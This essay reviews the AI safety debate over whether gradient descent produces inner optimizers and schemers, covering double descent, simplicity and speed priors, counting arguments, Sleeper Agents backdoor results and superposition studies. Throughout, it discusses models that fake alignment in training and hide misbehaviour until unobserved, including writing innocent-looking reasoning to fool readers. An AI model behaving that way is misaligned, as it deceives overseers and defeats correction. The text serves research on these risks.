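The commenter who wanted people to stop using the word "simple" made a similar point under *Inductive biases stick around*. Inner optimizers and the functions that SGD finds may both be compressible, but the two groups need not overlap, just as cats and dogs are both mammals but no cat is a dog. The commenter also suspected that the act of compression produces an agent. A smooth function may never apply a general method to a new situation, even if someone could in principle replace the function with that method.

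### What a loop costs inside a network

Search programs are short largely because they loop, reusing the same few lines of code to propose and score each candidate. Another commenter on the same post objected that a basic feed-forward network can't save space in this way. It uses each weight once per pass from input to output, so every round of the loop needs its own weights. If one round takes 10,000 weights, 50 rounds take 500,000.

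The objection depends on how we measure simplicity. If we measure it by program length, 50 identical layers are hardly more complex than one, because a program can copy a layer 50 times. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to that weight's own effect on the error, so it has no way to copy a layer, and each layer has to learn the same step separately. The same problem arises if we draw weights at random. If one layer in 1,000 happens to perform the step, the chance that 50 independent layers all do is 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, which corresponds to about 500 bits, compared with 10 bits for a single layer used 50 times.

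Even 500 bits is small next to a list of 20 million, so the objection doesn't rule out search. But it removes the advantage of running many rounds, which makes search less attractive than general methods that need only a few steps. The layers may also be less independent than the commenter assumed. If one round improves the answer and a second would improve it further, reducing the training error pushes the next layer towards a second round.

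Networks can learn to run optimization algorithms internally. One LessWrong writer had thought this would be extremely difficult, but later conceded that a paper had shown otherwise. The writer doubted that such an algorithm produces most of a transformer's output, and thought that gradient descent aimed at prediction sounded much less dangerous than a planner with its own goals.

The commenter's objection is weaker for other designs. A recurrent network feeds its output back through the same weights, so a loop needs no more weights than a single round. A transformer applies the same weights to every token of its input, but it does so in parallel, so sequential steps within one pass need different layers.

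The looping objection mostly fails for language models that write out long chains of reasoning. Such a model reads each new token back in before producing the next, so it runs the same weights repeatedly on its own earlier output. With 50 layers, a chain of 10,000 tokens allows up to 500,000 sequential steps. One set of weights can then learn to propose a plan, criticize it and try another, and reuse that skill as often as the problem requires.

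Models that search in their written reasoning aren't necessarily the inner optimizers Hubinger had in mind. The search takes place in text, and its goal often comes from the user's request instead of an objective stored in the weights. The search is also weak evidence for a simplicity bias, since developers deliberately train models to reason at length to improve their answers. The weights contribute the disposition to take up some goals and refuse others, which the 2019 argument barely covered.

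### Search on a fixed budget

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argued that the idea that search is the simplest solution reflects how people write programs. Programmers' time is expensive and computing time is cheap, so they prefer short code. Description length takes this preference to an extreme, because it ignores how long a program runs. Vendrov's example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order, and which he thinks is probably the shortest sorting program. On average, it needs about 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten items, and sorting 20 would take about 77 years at a billion shuffles a second.

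Training a neural network is different because the designers fix the amount of computation in advance, and gradient descent looks for the weights that make the best use of it. Vendrov's example allows 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation the network uses to evaluate candidates is unavailable for improving its first guess.

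That budget comes to 5 billion operations. A network that scored every route through a maze with ten two-way junctions would have about 4.9 million operations for each of the 1,024 routes. With 20 junctions it would have about 4,800 per route, and with 30 it would have fewer than five. A search that spreads outwards from the entrance one square per step and never visits a square twice needs few operations, but in 50 sequential steps it would only find exits within 50 squares of the entrance.

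Vendrov therefore expects trained networks to contain something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics, but he allows for exceptions. Randomized mazes have few regularities to exploit, so a network loses little by searching, and a simplicity bias might then be enough to favour search. The brain's design had to fit into a small genome, a limit on description length that current networks lack but future training methods might impose. His argument also leaves room for other kinds of goal-directed system. A thermostat acts on the difference between the temperature and a target without considering alternatives, and a network could pursue a goal in a similar but far more sophisticated way.

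How much this matters for safety depends on what counts as search. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose argument for inner search Vendrov had quoted, replied that a search process is anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good plan. Human problem solvers do this mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies. Vendrov thinks someone who considers a few dozen possibilities is barely searching. Vendrov's argument works against networks that score thousands of candidates, but Wentworth's general problem solver could be efficient enough to fit the budget and still have the wrong goal.

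Hubinger wanted to define optimizers by their internal structure. He said in the AXRP interview that it is hard to estimate how often training produces them without knowing what they look like inside, because inductive biases act on a model's internals. This makes sense, but the estimate then depends on the definition. A narrow definition lowers the estimate and leaves out some dangerous systems.

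Vendrov also cited double descent, as a concession to the other side. He wrote that *Deep Double Descent* had shown that gradient descent favours simpler models in the overparameterized regime, and that all modern deep models are in this regime. But the paper did not measure simplicity, and large language models are well short of that regime during pretraining. Neither error affects his conclusion, because he went on to doubt that this kind of simplicity means a short description.

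In the comments he said he thought gradient descent finds functions with a small norm. A reader replied that behaviours with short descriptions should fill more of the space of possible weights, so training that starts from a random point should tend to land on them. Vendrov offered a counterexample, a model made of a single square grid of weights. Almost no random grid has a description shorter than the grid itself, so the bias towards short descriptions is negligible. Deep networks have much more redundancy than one grid, and the experiments with random networks suggest their bias is stronger.

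### From inner optimizers to schemers

Later arguments about scheming mostly skip the step that Vendrov attacked. Mark Xu, in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (2020), assumes that any sufficiently powerful model is an optimizer. Hubinger, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), an edited talk transcript, similarly pictures a model as a store of knowledge about the world, a procedure for optimizing and an objective, though he doubts that real models will divide up so neatly. Both then ask which objective training will produce.

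Hubinger compares three kinds of model that all behave perfectly in training. The first has the trainers' goal built in. The second aims to find out what the trainers want and do it, which he calls corrigible alignment. The third is a schemer. Hubinger thinks the schemer is the default outcome, and he argues for this under each of two assumptions about inductive bias because he finds the evidence too confusing to choose between them.

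Under *high path dependence*, training runs can end in very different models depending on what each learned first. Among other evidence, Hubinger cites copies of BERT, an early language model, that were fine-tuned the same way but performed very differently on related tasks. For the high path dependence case, he compares the routes that training could take. A model first acquires rough proxies for the goal, such as a detector for gold coins, along with knowledge of the world. Both improve together, with diminishing returns, so the model will probably understand what its trainers want before its proxies exactly match that goal.

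Training can then improve performance by connecting the model's actions to that understanding. It could replace the proxies with a pointer to what the trainers want, but a pointer is easy to get slightly wrong. A duckling, for example, identifies its mother as the first thing it sees, which fails if a human raised it. Hubinger thinks it is easier to make the model pursue its existing proxies over the long term. A model that wants coins forever and knows it is in training has a reason to do exactly what its trainers want for now.

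A commenter doubted both halves of this comparison. They argued that making a goal long-term takes more than a small change if the model can't yet plan that far ahead. They also argued that the proxies would probably use the same internal concepts as the model's knowledge of the world, so the proxies would improve as that knowledge did and no large gap would open between the two. Double descent has no role in this half of the talk.

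Under *low path dependence*, every training run converges on much the same solution, the simplest one that fits. Hubinger leaned slightly towards this view, based on evidence that networks sometimes settle on an exact algorithm after very long training and on work by Mingard and colleagues comparing trained networks with random ones. He then argued that a schemer is the simplest model because it can have any long-term goal, while the other models must encode something about what the trainers want.

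Xu had reached the opposite conclusion about simplicity two years earlier. The table illustrates the argument with invented sizes of 1,000 bits for the trainers' goal, 50 for a pointer to it, 900 for a well-developed proxy and 20 for the simplest long-term goal. Every model needs the 1,000-bit description of the trainers' goal as part of its knowledge of the world.

| Model | Own objective | Total bits |
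|---|---|---|
| Trainers' goal built in | A second copy of the goal | 2,000 |
| Corrigible | A pointer to the goal | 1,050 |
| Schemer, late in training | A well-developed proxy | 1,900 |
| Schemer, simplest possible | The simplest long-term goal | 1,020 |

Xu expected a schemer to arise late in training with a fairly complicated proxy, because a model that understands enough to scheme will already have one. He therefore thought that a simplicity bias would slightly favour corrigible models. He thought the simplest schemer would have an even shorter description than a corrigible model, but saw no plausible path by which SGD would reach it. Hubinger's low path dependence case assumes that the path doesn't matter, so the simplicity bias would select the simplest schemer.

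Even then, the margin is small. The commenter who doubted the high path dependence case pointed out that a schemer also has to locate the trainers' goal within its knowledge to play along. If that takes the same 50-bit pointer, the simplest schemer needs 1,070 bits, more than the corrigible model. If every model's knowledge already includes the pointer, a corrigible model can use it too. A bias towards short descriptions could therefore favour either model, and nobody has measured any of these sizes.

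### Speed against simplicity

Before each action, a schemer also has to work out that doing what the trainers want best serves its long-term goal, and Hubinger accepts that this makes it slower than the other two models. A speed prior would therefore favour honest models. It would also count against the kind of search Vendrov described.

Hubinger used double descent to argue that favouring fast models offers little hope of avoiding inner optimizers. He showed the curve for transformers trained on translation and argued that the smallest network that fits the training data exactly would sit at the interpolation threshold, where test error is worst. His explanation is that real-world data follow a simplicity prior, so selecting for speed leads to poor generalization. In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* he had also taken the same results as evidence for speed priors.

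The double descent curve is poor evidence against favouring speed. The peak appears when a network barely large enough to fit the training data perfectly is trained until it does, and early stopping often removes it. A procedure that weighed speed against fit could choose a smaller network and leave the hard-to-fit examples unfitted. The experiment also records only what SGD finds at each network size, which need not be the fastest function that fits the data.

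Hubinger's other reason is better. Developers build bigger models because they perform better, so a strict limit on computation would hurt performance. This is true whether or not double descent exists. But the argument is about network size, and among networks of the same size that predict equally well, a preference for quick solutions might not hurt performance. Another commenter argued that limited computation always creates some preference for quick solutions, because a model that uses less computation on one part of a task has more left for the rest.

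Someone asked Hubinger whether he would be more optimistic about a speed prior if double descent turned out to be easy to eliminate or irrelevant. He said that the curve was only "a piece of evidence about the problem", and that removing it might leave the underlying bias unchanged. He also predicted that double descent should disappear if a training procedure could consider models from simplest to most complex, because the first good fit it found would also generalize best.

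Chains of reasoning let a model spend more computation on hard questions than on easy ones, so pressure to keep them short acts on the average amount of computation. Hubinger suggested that such pressure might make a model honest on easy inputs, where scheming would waste computation, but not on hard ones. He doubted that reading the reasoning would help much, since a scheming model can write text that looks innocent. He guessed that reading it would provide about two bits of evidence in favour of honest models, while the bias against them might be anywhere from 10 to 10,000 bits.

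Hubinger's talk uses double descent at one point, to dismiss the main consideration against his conclusion in the low path dependence case. Without double descent, that conclusion depends on the claim that speed is impractical to enforce and on the disputed ranking in the table.

### The remaining citations

LessWrong lists Xu's post among the pages that link to *Inductive biases stick around*, but he never mentions double descent by name. His case for schemers consists of a counting argument and an account of training in which a model learns enough to deceive before its goals are right. He illustrates the account with a toy model in which four abilities grow at assumed rates and deception becomes possible at step 125, well before the model becomes corrigible. A citation about inductive bias could support his remark that SGD is likely to have some bias, or his appeals to simplicity, which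 do not all favour schemers. He argues that caring about apples only in the current training episode is more complicated than caring about apples in general, so training is less likely to produce it. This helps his case, because a model has to care about later episodes to have a reason to scheme. But his comparison of description lengths slightly favours corrigible models. None of these arguments depends on larger models being simpler than smaller ones.

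Hubinger's *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021) links to Xu's post, but LessWrong's list for the double descent follow-up includes neither the 2021 post nor his 2022 talk. The 2021 post asks developers to specify what kind of model they want and why their training should produce it. Developers could appeal to simplicity as one such reason, but double descent would not establish it, for the reasons already given. The format is useful with or without double descent.

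In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith also asks whether SGD selects for simplicity. He cites Mingard's evidence that random networks tend to compute simple functions, and the Levin bound, a theoretical result that predicts this. He says he has not investigated it in depth, and assumes for the sake of argument that some such bias exists. This assumption does not depend on the second descent.

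Seth Herd's essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) imagines a capable, well-meaning language model that reasons at length about long tasks, and explicitly assumes that no inner optimizer is hidden in its weights. The danger is that the model, while checking why it is pursuing some subgoal, starts to reason about what its top-level goals really are and considers situations far from anything in its training. It might conclude, for example, that keeping people from harm means forcing them to be safe.

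Inductive biases matter because they determine how a model's training carries over to such situations. Herd describes them as the network's way of making something like the simplest model that fits the data. His argument requires only that the training data leave open how the model will behave in such situations, which is true of any model and any bias, so he would have the same worry if larger networks were more complicated than smaller ones.

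As of August 2026, the latest entry on the list for *Inductive biases stick around* was a comment from December 2025. Hubinger's 2022 talk has been linked to more recently, in a February 2026 post called *The Dawn of AI Scheming*. One reader who went back to a summary of the talk thought that recent evidence of models noticing when they are being tested supported parts of it. But the reader wanted the analysis of simplicity and speed redone, because today's systems first learn a distorted version of human thinking from internet text, which later training modifies.

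## Does the success of overparameterized networks refute counting arguments for scheming?

It's unclear whether simplicity favors scheming, because nobody has measured the description lengths involved. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* contains a different argument, based on the number of possible goals rather than their description lengths. He thinks some version of it underlies most of the other arguments he knows of for expecting schemers.

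In the strict version of the argument, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training, while a schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the current training episode. Whether it cares about gold coins or prime numbers, earning high reward now lets it keep that goal and pursue it later. There are therefore "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

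Carlsmith describes the strict version without endorsing it, and puts more weight on what he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

### A parody about overfitting

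In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) apply the reasoning of the counting argument for scheming to overfitting. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on examples it has not seen. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalize, so SGD should produce one that overfits. That conclusion is false, since overparameterized networks usually generalize, and Belrose and Pope infer that this way of arguing is unsound.

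They illustrate the parody with an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add four-digit numbers. With 10,000 possible values for each number, there are 100 million input pairs and 19,999 possible sums. There are 19,999^100,000,000 functions that assign one of these sums to each pair, a number with about 430 million digits. The 992 training problems fix 992 of the outputs and leave 99,999,008 free, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly still has about 430 million digits.

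The trained networks generalized, even though the share of these functions with more than 50% test accuracy was so small that Belrose and Pope could not compute it with standard high-precision software. The share can still be estimated by hand. A function drawn at random has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each unseen problem right, so its chance of getting at least half of them right is about 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million.

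The parody also implies that bigger networks should do worse, since they can represent more functions and most of the extra ones are bad. Belrose and Pope reply that wider networks usually generalize better and never generalize worse. A footnote limits this claim to networks that use the maximal update parametrization, a rule for adjusting the initial weights and the learning rate to the width. Without some such limit, the claim would conflict with double descent, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that widening a network raised its test error at some widths. But error fell again when they widened networks past the peak, which counting functions gives no reason to expect, so on balance double descent supports Belrose and Pope.

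### Poisoned networks

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so SGD must avoid these functions for some other reason. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the training loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a validation set, a separate collection of labelled examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks classified nearly all the training examples correctly but did no better than chance on a third set of examples, so the poor performance generalized beyond the validation set.

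In one experiment with two classes, ordinary SGD reached 98.5% test accuracy, while the poisoned networks stayed below 53%. Many of the poisoned networks were close, in weight space, to the networks that SGD passed through on its way to the good solution. SGD does not sample evenly from the networks that fit the training data.

The experiment is less reassuring in another respect, because the poisoned networks fit the training data as perfectly as the good ones, and researchers could produce them at will by changing the loss. But the ordinary loss did not push networks towards failure on new data, so someone who expects schemers should explain what would push training towards them. Carlsmith's suggestion that schemers are numerous is not enough, because the poisoned networks show that SGD can pass very close to bad solutions without ending up at them.

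### Counting functions and counting files

A small example shows why the number of functions is a poor guide. There are 2⁸ = 256 functions that take three bits and return one, because each of the eight possible inputs can have either of two outputs. Suppose the correct function copies the first bit, and the training set contains every input except 110 and 111. Four of the 256 functions fit these six examples, one for each way of filling in the two missing outputs.

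If all four functions that fit the six examples have equal weight, the chance of getting both missing outputs right is 1 in 4, and average accuracy on them is 50%, the same as guessing. This holds for any six examples. A learner that treats all functions as equally likely can't learn anything about inputs it has not seen.

Now suppose a computer stores each function as a formula, using the symbols x₁, x₂, x₃, AND, OR and NOT. Each symbol takes three bits, and the formula sits at the start of an 18-bit file. Each operator is written before the things it applies to, so the computer can tell where the formula ends and ignore the rest. A short formula leaves many unused bits, which can take any value, so many different files compute the same function.

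| Outputs for 110 and 111 | Shortest formula | Bits used | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | x₁ | 3 | 32,768 |
| 0, 0 | x₁ AND NOT x₂ | 12 | 64 |
| 1, 0 | x₁ AND NOT (x₂ AND x₃) | 18 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | x₁ AND (NOT x₂ OR x₃) | 18 | 1 |

A file picked at random from these gives the correct function 99.8% of the time. The table counts only one shortest formula per function. Counting other ways of writing the same functions would increase all four numbers but leave the first far ahead. Every file has the same weight, but functions with shorter formulas have much more weight in total, because each extra bit in a formula halves the number of files that contain it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, since it makes long formulas unlikely without excluding them.

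The preference for short formulas helps only if the correct function is simple. If the correct function had been x₁ AND NOT x₂, the six training examples would be the same, and a random file would still almost always compute x₁, which is wrong on both missing inputs.

Belrose and Pope trace the failure of both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some of them. They argue that dice obey this rule because people build them to, and that the rule gives contradictory answers when we divide up the possibilities differently. In the three-bit example, for instance, indifference between functions gives the correct function a probability of 25%, while indifference between files gives it 99.8%.

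A commenter who had read a draft of the essay preferred the draft's diagnosis that the parody counts functions when it should count parameter settings. Belrose replied that indifference reasoning is inappropriate in general. She accepts calculations that use the actual distribution of a network's initial weights but would not call them counting arguments.

### Hubinger's count of schemers

In the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger agreed that a count over functions fails and said he had never believed in one. He thinks we should count programs or parameter settings. He gave the example of data points that lie along a line. A huge number of programs implement the line, though there may seem to be only one way to do it and many ways to memorize the points while doing something arbitrary elsewhere. The number is huge because the shortest of these programs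 leaves the most room for bits that do nothing, such as comments in the code. Counted this way, programs that generalize outnumber programs that memorize, as in the table.

This is a good reply to the parody, but it conflicts with something Hubinger had said before. In his 2022 talk on deceptive alignment, someone asked whether he was counting functions or parameter settings. He said that several settings can implement the same function but that the correspondence is "pretty close" to one-to-one. If the correspondence were one-to-one, counting parameter settings would predict overfitting just as counting functions does. His reply works only if some functions have vastly more implementations than others.

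He then applied the corrected count to schemers. He assumed that a model consists of a world model, a search procedure and an objective, and that schemers and aligned models need the same number of bits for everything except the objective. He let *a* be the number of bits in the simplest aligned objective. A schemer needs *l* bits to make its objective long-term and another *b* bits to specify which long-term objective it has.

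Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 12 bits of space for its objective, and that *a* = 10, *l* = 6 and *b* = 5. The aligned objective takes *a* = 10 bits and leaves two free, so 4 of the possible settings are aligned. Each long-term objective takes *l* + *b* = 11 bits, so it has only 2 settings and is less common than the aligned one. But there are 32 long-term objectives, with 64 settings in total, so schemers outnumber aligned models 16 to 1. If the aligned objective took only 4 bits, it would have 256 settings, and aligned models would outnumber schemers 4 to 1.

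The result depends on whether *l* is smaller than *a*, which Hubinger acknowledged people could dispute. Another commenter pointed out that he had allowed only one kind of non-schemer. Many other objectives might track reward closely enough to score well in training without being long-term, and each would add to the settings that produce non-schemers. Hubinger agreed, and defended the calculation as a simple model meant to show that a counting argument can be consistent with good generalization. It does show that, but it doesn't show that schemers are likely, because the sizes it uses are assumptions.

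Hubinger went further and argued that the success of neural networks supports his own side. He wrote that the absence of overfitting is "the entire reason why deceptive alignment is likely". Networks learn simple patterns that account for a lot of data, and he thinks scheming may be such a pattern. If networks tended to memorize, he would worry about scheming much less, though they would also be less capable.

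Double descent came up again in the thread, where comments of 29 February and 4 March 2024 cite *Inductive biases stick around*. When a reader asked why networks with more parameters generalize better, Hubinger gave a version of its argument with an added mechanism. He said that a larger network can represent algorithms that need more computation, so the bias towards fast algorithms matters less and the bias towards simple ones matters more. He also repeated his 2019 inference that networks which generalize better must be simpler.

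Belrose and Pope's observation about width is much stronger evidence against counting all functions equally than for Hubinger's alternative, because smoother functions could also explain the better predictions.

### Does a model have a place to store its goal?

Hubinger's calculation assumes that a model has a separate objective whose content can vary, which Carlsmith calls a "goal slot". Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce one. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that a model flexible enough to pursue any goal is less efficient than one specialized in a single task, because it has to learn and keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal. They see an AI's goals as a way of describing its behaviour, so they deny that we can count goals first and then infer the behaviour.

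They think even an explicit internal objective might not produce a schemer. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, the system would find ones that exploit quirks in the classifier, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That would be a serious failure, but not a strategic one like blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits.

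John Wentworth replied that training a whole system for one task does not stop it from developing separate parts, since living things developed separate parts under evolution. He also thinks a sound version of the counting argument exists, in which general-purpose search appears because it compresses the data, the same reason that overparameterized networks generalize. But he doubts that search is a compressed solution in current architectures, and he expects most of the danger to come from future designs.

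Belrose explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that she and Pope attacked the idea of goal slots to block one way of rescuing the counting argument, not to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. This narrows the disagreement, because a model trained to pursue long-term goals might scheme whether or not those goals occupy a slot. Their criticism still applies to Hubinger's arithmetic, which assumes that an objective can be swapped without changing the rest of the model.

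### A guess made in ignorance

Carlsmith's reply, which does not depend on bits, is that the hazy argument is a starting point for someone who does not know which goals SGD favours. Similarly, if a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, and Bob went out to eat, the numbers are a good reason to take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food, even though nobody thinks he chose a restaurant at random. On Carlsmith's view, the failure of a similar guess about overfitting does not show that training disfavours schemers.

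He also said that direct evidence that SGD disfavours schemers could easily make them seem quite unlikely, regardless of the counting argument. If we learn that Bob dislikes Chinese food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. The success of overparameterized networks is this kind of direct evidence about overfitting. Whether it is also evidence about scheming depends on how much overfitting and scheming have in common.

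An overfitted network fails on ordinary new examples, while a schemer deliberately performs well on them. A bias towards functions that extend the pattern in the training data removes overfitted networks but may leave schemers. So the failure of the counting argument for overfitting does not show that SGD avoids schemers. It does weaken the hazy counting argument for scheming, which gives scheming substantial weight because there are lots of ways to be a schemer. The same reasoning would have been badly wrong about overfitting in modern networks, the one case that researchers could check.

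One commenter defended the earlier worry about overfitting, arguing that training neural networks well is not trivial and that practitioners probably had to overfit many of them before they learned to avoid it. If the same is true of scheming, the first attempts might go wrong too. The historical point is fair, but developers would have to notice scheming to learn from it, and a competent schemer would try to prevent that.

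### Nobody has done the count

If parameter settings are the right thing to count, someone has to show that more of them lead to scheming. Belrose argued that reasoning about programs of different lengths does not transfer to deep learning, which adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed structure, size and running time. She also does not accept a rule that favours short programs as a neutral starting point, because it contains a strong assumption about what is likely.

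Hubinger agreed that his idealized setting, in which every possible program competes, is an inaccurate model of neural networks in many ways. He said he had used it to expose a mistake in the parody and would gladly count over the actual parameter space, but he did not think anyone understood that space well enough. Belrose suggested the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of the functions that very wide networks compute when their weights are random. Hubinger called this exactly the sort of counting argument he likes, but said it is hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception. Belrose told him to make the argument, since she had not seen it anywhere.

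Scherlis and Belrose (2025) later worked on estimating the probability of sampling a trained network at random. Counting parameter settings requires this probability. Comparing it for schemers and honest models would show which takes up more of the space of possible weights.

Nobody can compare how many parameter settings produce schemers and how many produce honest models without a way to recognize a schemer. Networks that generalize badly are easy to identify because they get test examples wrong, but schemers and honest models give the same answers on ordinary tests. Even an exact count would leave out the effect of SGD, which did much better than random sampling in several of the experiments with small training sets. The counting argument for schemers is therefore untested, and refuting the version that counts functions does not change how likely a count of parameter settings is to support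 it.

### Smoothness as evidence against scheming

Belrose and Pope also give a positive reason to think that SGD disfavours schemers. Neural networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues show that it is no longer in a test and could get away with misbehaving. This argument relies on smoothness, the sense of "simple" that the experiments on network width support best. If larger networks are smoother, the argument implies that scale makes scheming less likely, which is the opposite of Hubinger's conclusion.

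The argument is also inconclusive. A commenter objected that language models already change their behaviour dramatically, and often surprisingly, when the initial prompt changes. A cue that looks subtle in the input may also correspond to a large difference in a network's internal representation, so a function that is smooth in that representation could still switch sharply. In the three-bit example, the function that copies x₁ has the shortest formula available, yet its answer flips whenever x₁ changes.

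Belrose and Pope also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming requires. The same commenter replied that this applies at most to a single pass through the network, since systems built on language models can carry out such chains over many passes. Belrose answered that each pass only mimics patterns in the training data, so a chain will contain scheming only where the data makes scheming likely. This answer applies better to a model trained only to predict text than to one also trained with rewards on long tasks. Hubinger thinks scheming is unlikely in a model that has only been through pretraining, and worries mainly about what comes after it.

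Hubinger cited his group's *Sleeper Agents* experiments as evidence. Researchers deliberately trained models to behave badly in response to a trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training. He reported that safety training removed it from small models but not from large ones, and that the models' written reasoning became more deceptive under adversarial training. He considered this the strongest evidence available on whether training would remove deception. A critic in the thread thought it was only a tiny amount of evidence, because a planted behaviour may respond to training very differently from deception that arises as a means to some other goal. The experiments show that a bias towards smoothness does not reliably erase a sharp switch in behaviour once it exists, but they do not show whether training would create one.

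### What good test results imply about new situations

Success on test data is evidence about how a model behaves on inputs from the same source. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees an opportunity that occurs once in a million ordinary inputs. A test with 10,000 inputs would include such an opportunity about 1% of the time, and even then the test error would barely change. If the source of the test data never produces the opportunity, no amount of test data will reveal the misbehavior.

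Belrose and Pope also report that John Miller and colleagues found that training performance predicts test performance very well, even when the test set looks fairly different. A commenter pointed out that the main plot in Miller's paper instead seems to compare accuracy on ordinary test data with accuracy on data from a different source. The result is still reassuring about moderate changes, such as new photographs of familiar objects, but much less so about situations in which a model's incentives change.

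Langosco and colleagues (2023) showed that this kind of failure can happen without scheming. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin, and it would have passed any number of test levels with the coin in the usual place. When they randomized the coin's position in a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to collect it.

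The reviewer of the essay who described this experiment took it as evidence against the counting argument, because the agent learned the intended rule even though an astronomical number of strange rules would fit the randomized levels. A commenter, apparently Steven Byrnes, replied that the game agents were nowhere near capable of scheming. A model that can scheme could perform well on any set of training levels with nearly any goal, because it can play along. Adding varied examples helps only if the unwanted goal produces different behaviour on them.

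Byrnes's point also limits counting arguments, and he accepted that they provide negligible evidence if other reasons already rule out deliberate scheming. They concern which goal a model would have if it could scheme, so they cannot establish that training will produce such a model. The reviewer first rated the essay's main point very highly but lowered the rating sharply after reading Byrnes's comment.

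The reviewer still doubted that counting added anything to the argument. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 60%, likely between 57% and 63%. Once we weight the possibilities by how probable they are, their number no longer matters separately. Another participant replied that under every reasonable weighting he could think of, the unwanted ways of generalizing are together more probable than the wanted one. That claim is about how probable each way of generalizing is, so it needs evidence about neural networks.

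The two sides also disagree about how unfamiliar future situations will be. In the discussion, one of the essay's defenders argued that the change from training to deployment is usually mild, and that developers keep retraining models on deployment data. A critic expected much larger changes once AI systems act on their own, do research and gain real power. The critic gave the analogy of a tank detector trained on daytime photographs with tanks and night-time photographs without them, which might learn to detect daylight instead of tanks. Retraining helps if mistakes are visible, but much less if a model behaves well until a mistake would be impossible to correct.

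The dispute over what to count has continued. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post of May 2026 that cites Belrose and Pope, gives the general form of the argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares such arguments to creationist calculations of the odds that a complex organism could appear all at once. Those calculations ignore natural selection, which keeps useful changes and removes harmful ones over many generations. Gradient descent also builds a network gradually, so the comparison is a good objection to treating training as a single random draw. But selection removes only traits that affect survival. Similarly, gradient descent can correct a model's goal only where the goal affects the training loss, and a schemer's goal would have little effect on that loss.

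Belrose and Pope nevertheless concluded that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. One critic agreed that the counting arguments were weak but thought it was too early for such confidence. Another put the probability of serious spontaneous scheming before AI makes human workers obsolete at about 25%, and the chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe at 30%, which gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe overall. On the forum, Belrose defended using "no evidence" to mean a negligible amount of evidence. That is a reasonable description of the evidence from counting functions, but the 0.1% estimate also needs evidence that SGD disfavours schemers, and good performance on test data provides very little.

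## What happens inside a network during double descent?

In 2019, Hubinger used double descent as a premise in an argument about inner optimizers. A few years later, other safety researchers studied double descent itself in networks small enough to inspect, asking what changes inside a network as its test error rises and falls.

### Superposition

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network's internal computations produce its answers. They describe networks in terms of features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, such as whether a passage mentions a particular city. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, which they call superposition.

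Two neurons are enough to show how superposition works. Their two values are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and each feature can have its own arrow in that plane. Five arrows spaced 72 degrees apart interfere with each other, unlike two arrows at right angles. Suppose each arrow is about 1.2 units long and one feature is present. The dot product of the point with each arrow is about 1.45 for the feature that is present, 0.45 for its two neighbours and −1.17 for the other two. The network can subtract 0.45 from each result and set negative values to zero, which leaves 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the rest. This works badly when several features are present at once, so superposition suits sparse features, which are absent from most inputs.

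### From storing examples to storing features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, studied what such a network does when its training data are limited. They had earlier studied superposition only with unlimited data.

Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. Each number was zero with probability 99.9% and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so a typical input had about ten active features. They then rescaled every input to length 1. The network had to squeeze the list into two numbers and reconstruct it:

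h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W holds a two-dimensional vector for each feature, b a constant for each feature, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The loss is the sum of squared differences between x and x′. Henighan and colleagues varied the number of training examples, T, and trained each network for 50,000 steps on its full training set.

With few training examples, the arrows for the features formed no meaningful pattern, but the plotted pairs h for the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network was using the pentagon trick on whole examples, as if each were a single feature. With many examples, the arrows for five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other features. With an intermediate number of examples, neither pattern was clear.

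They tracked the change by measuring how much of the two-dimensional space each example had to itself:

D = |h|² / Σⱼ (ĥ · hⱼ)²

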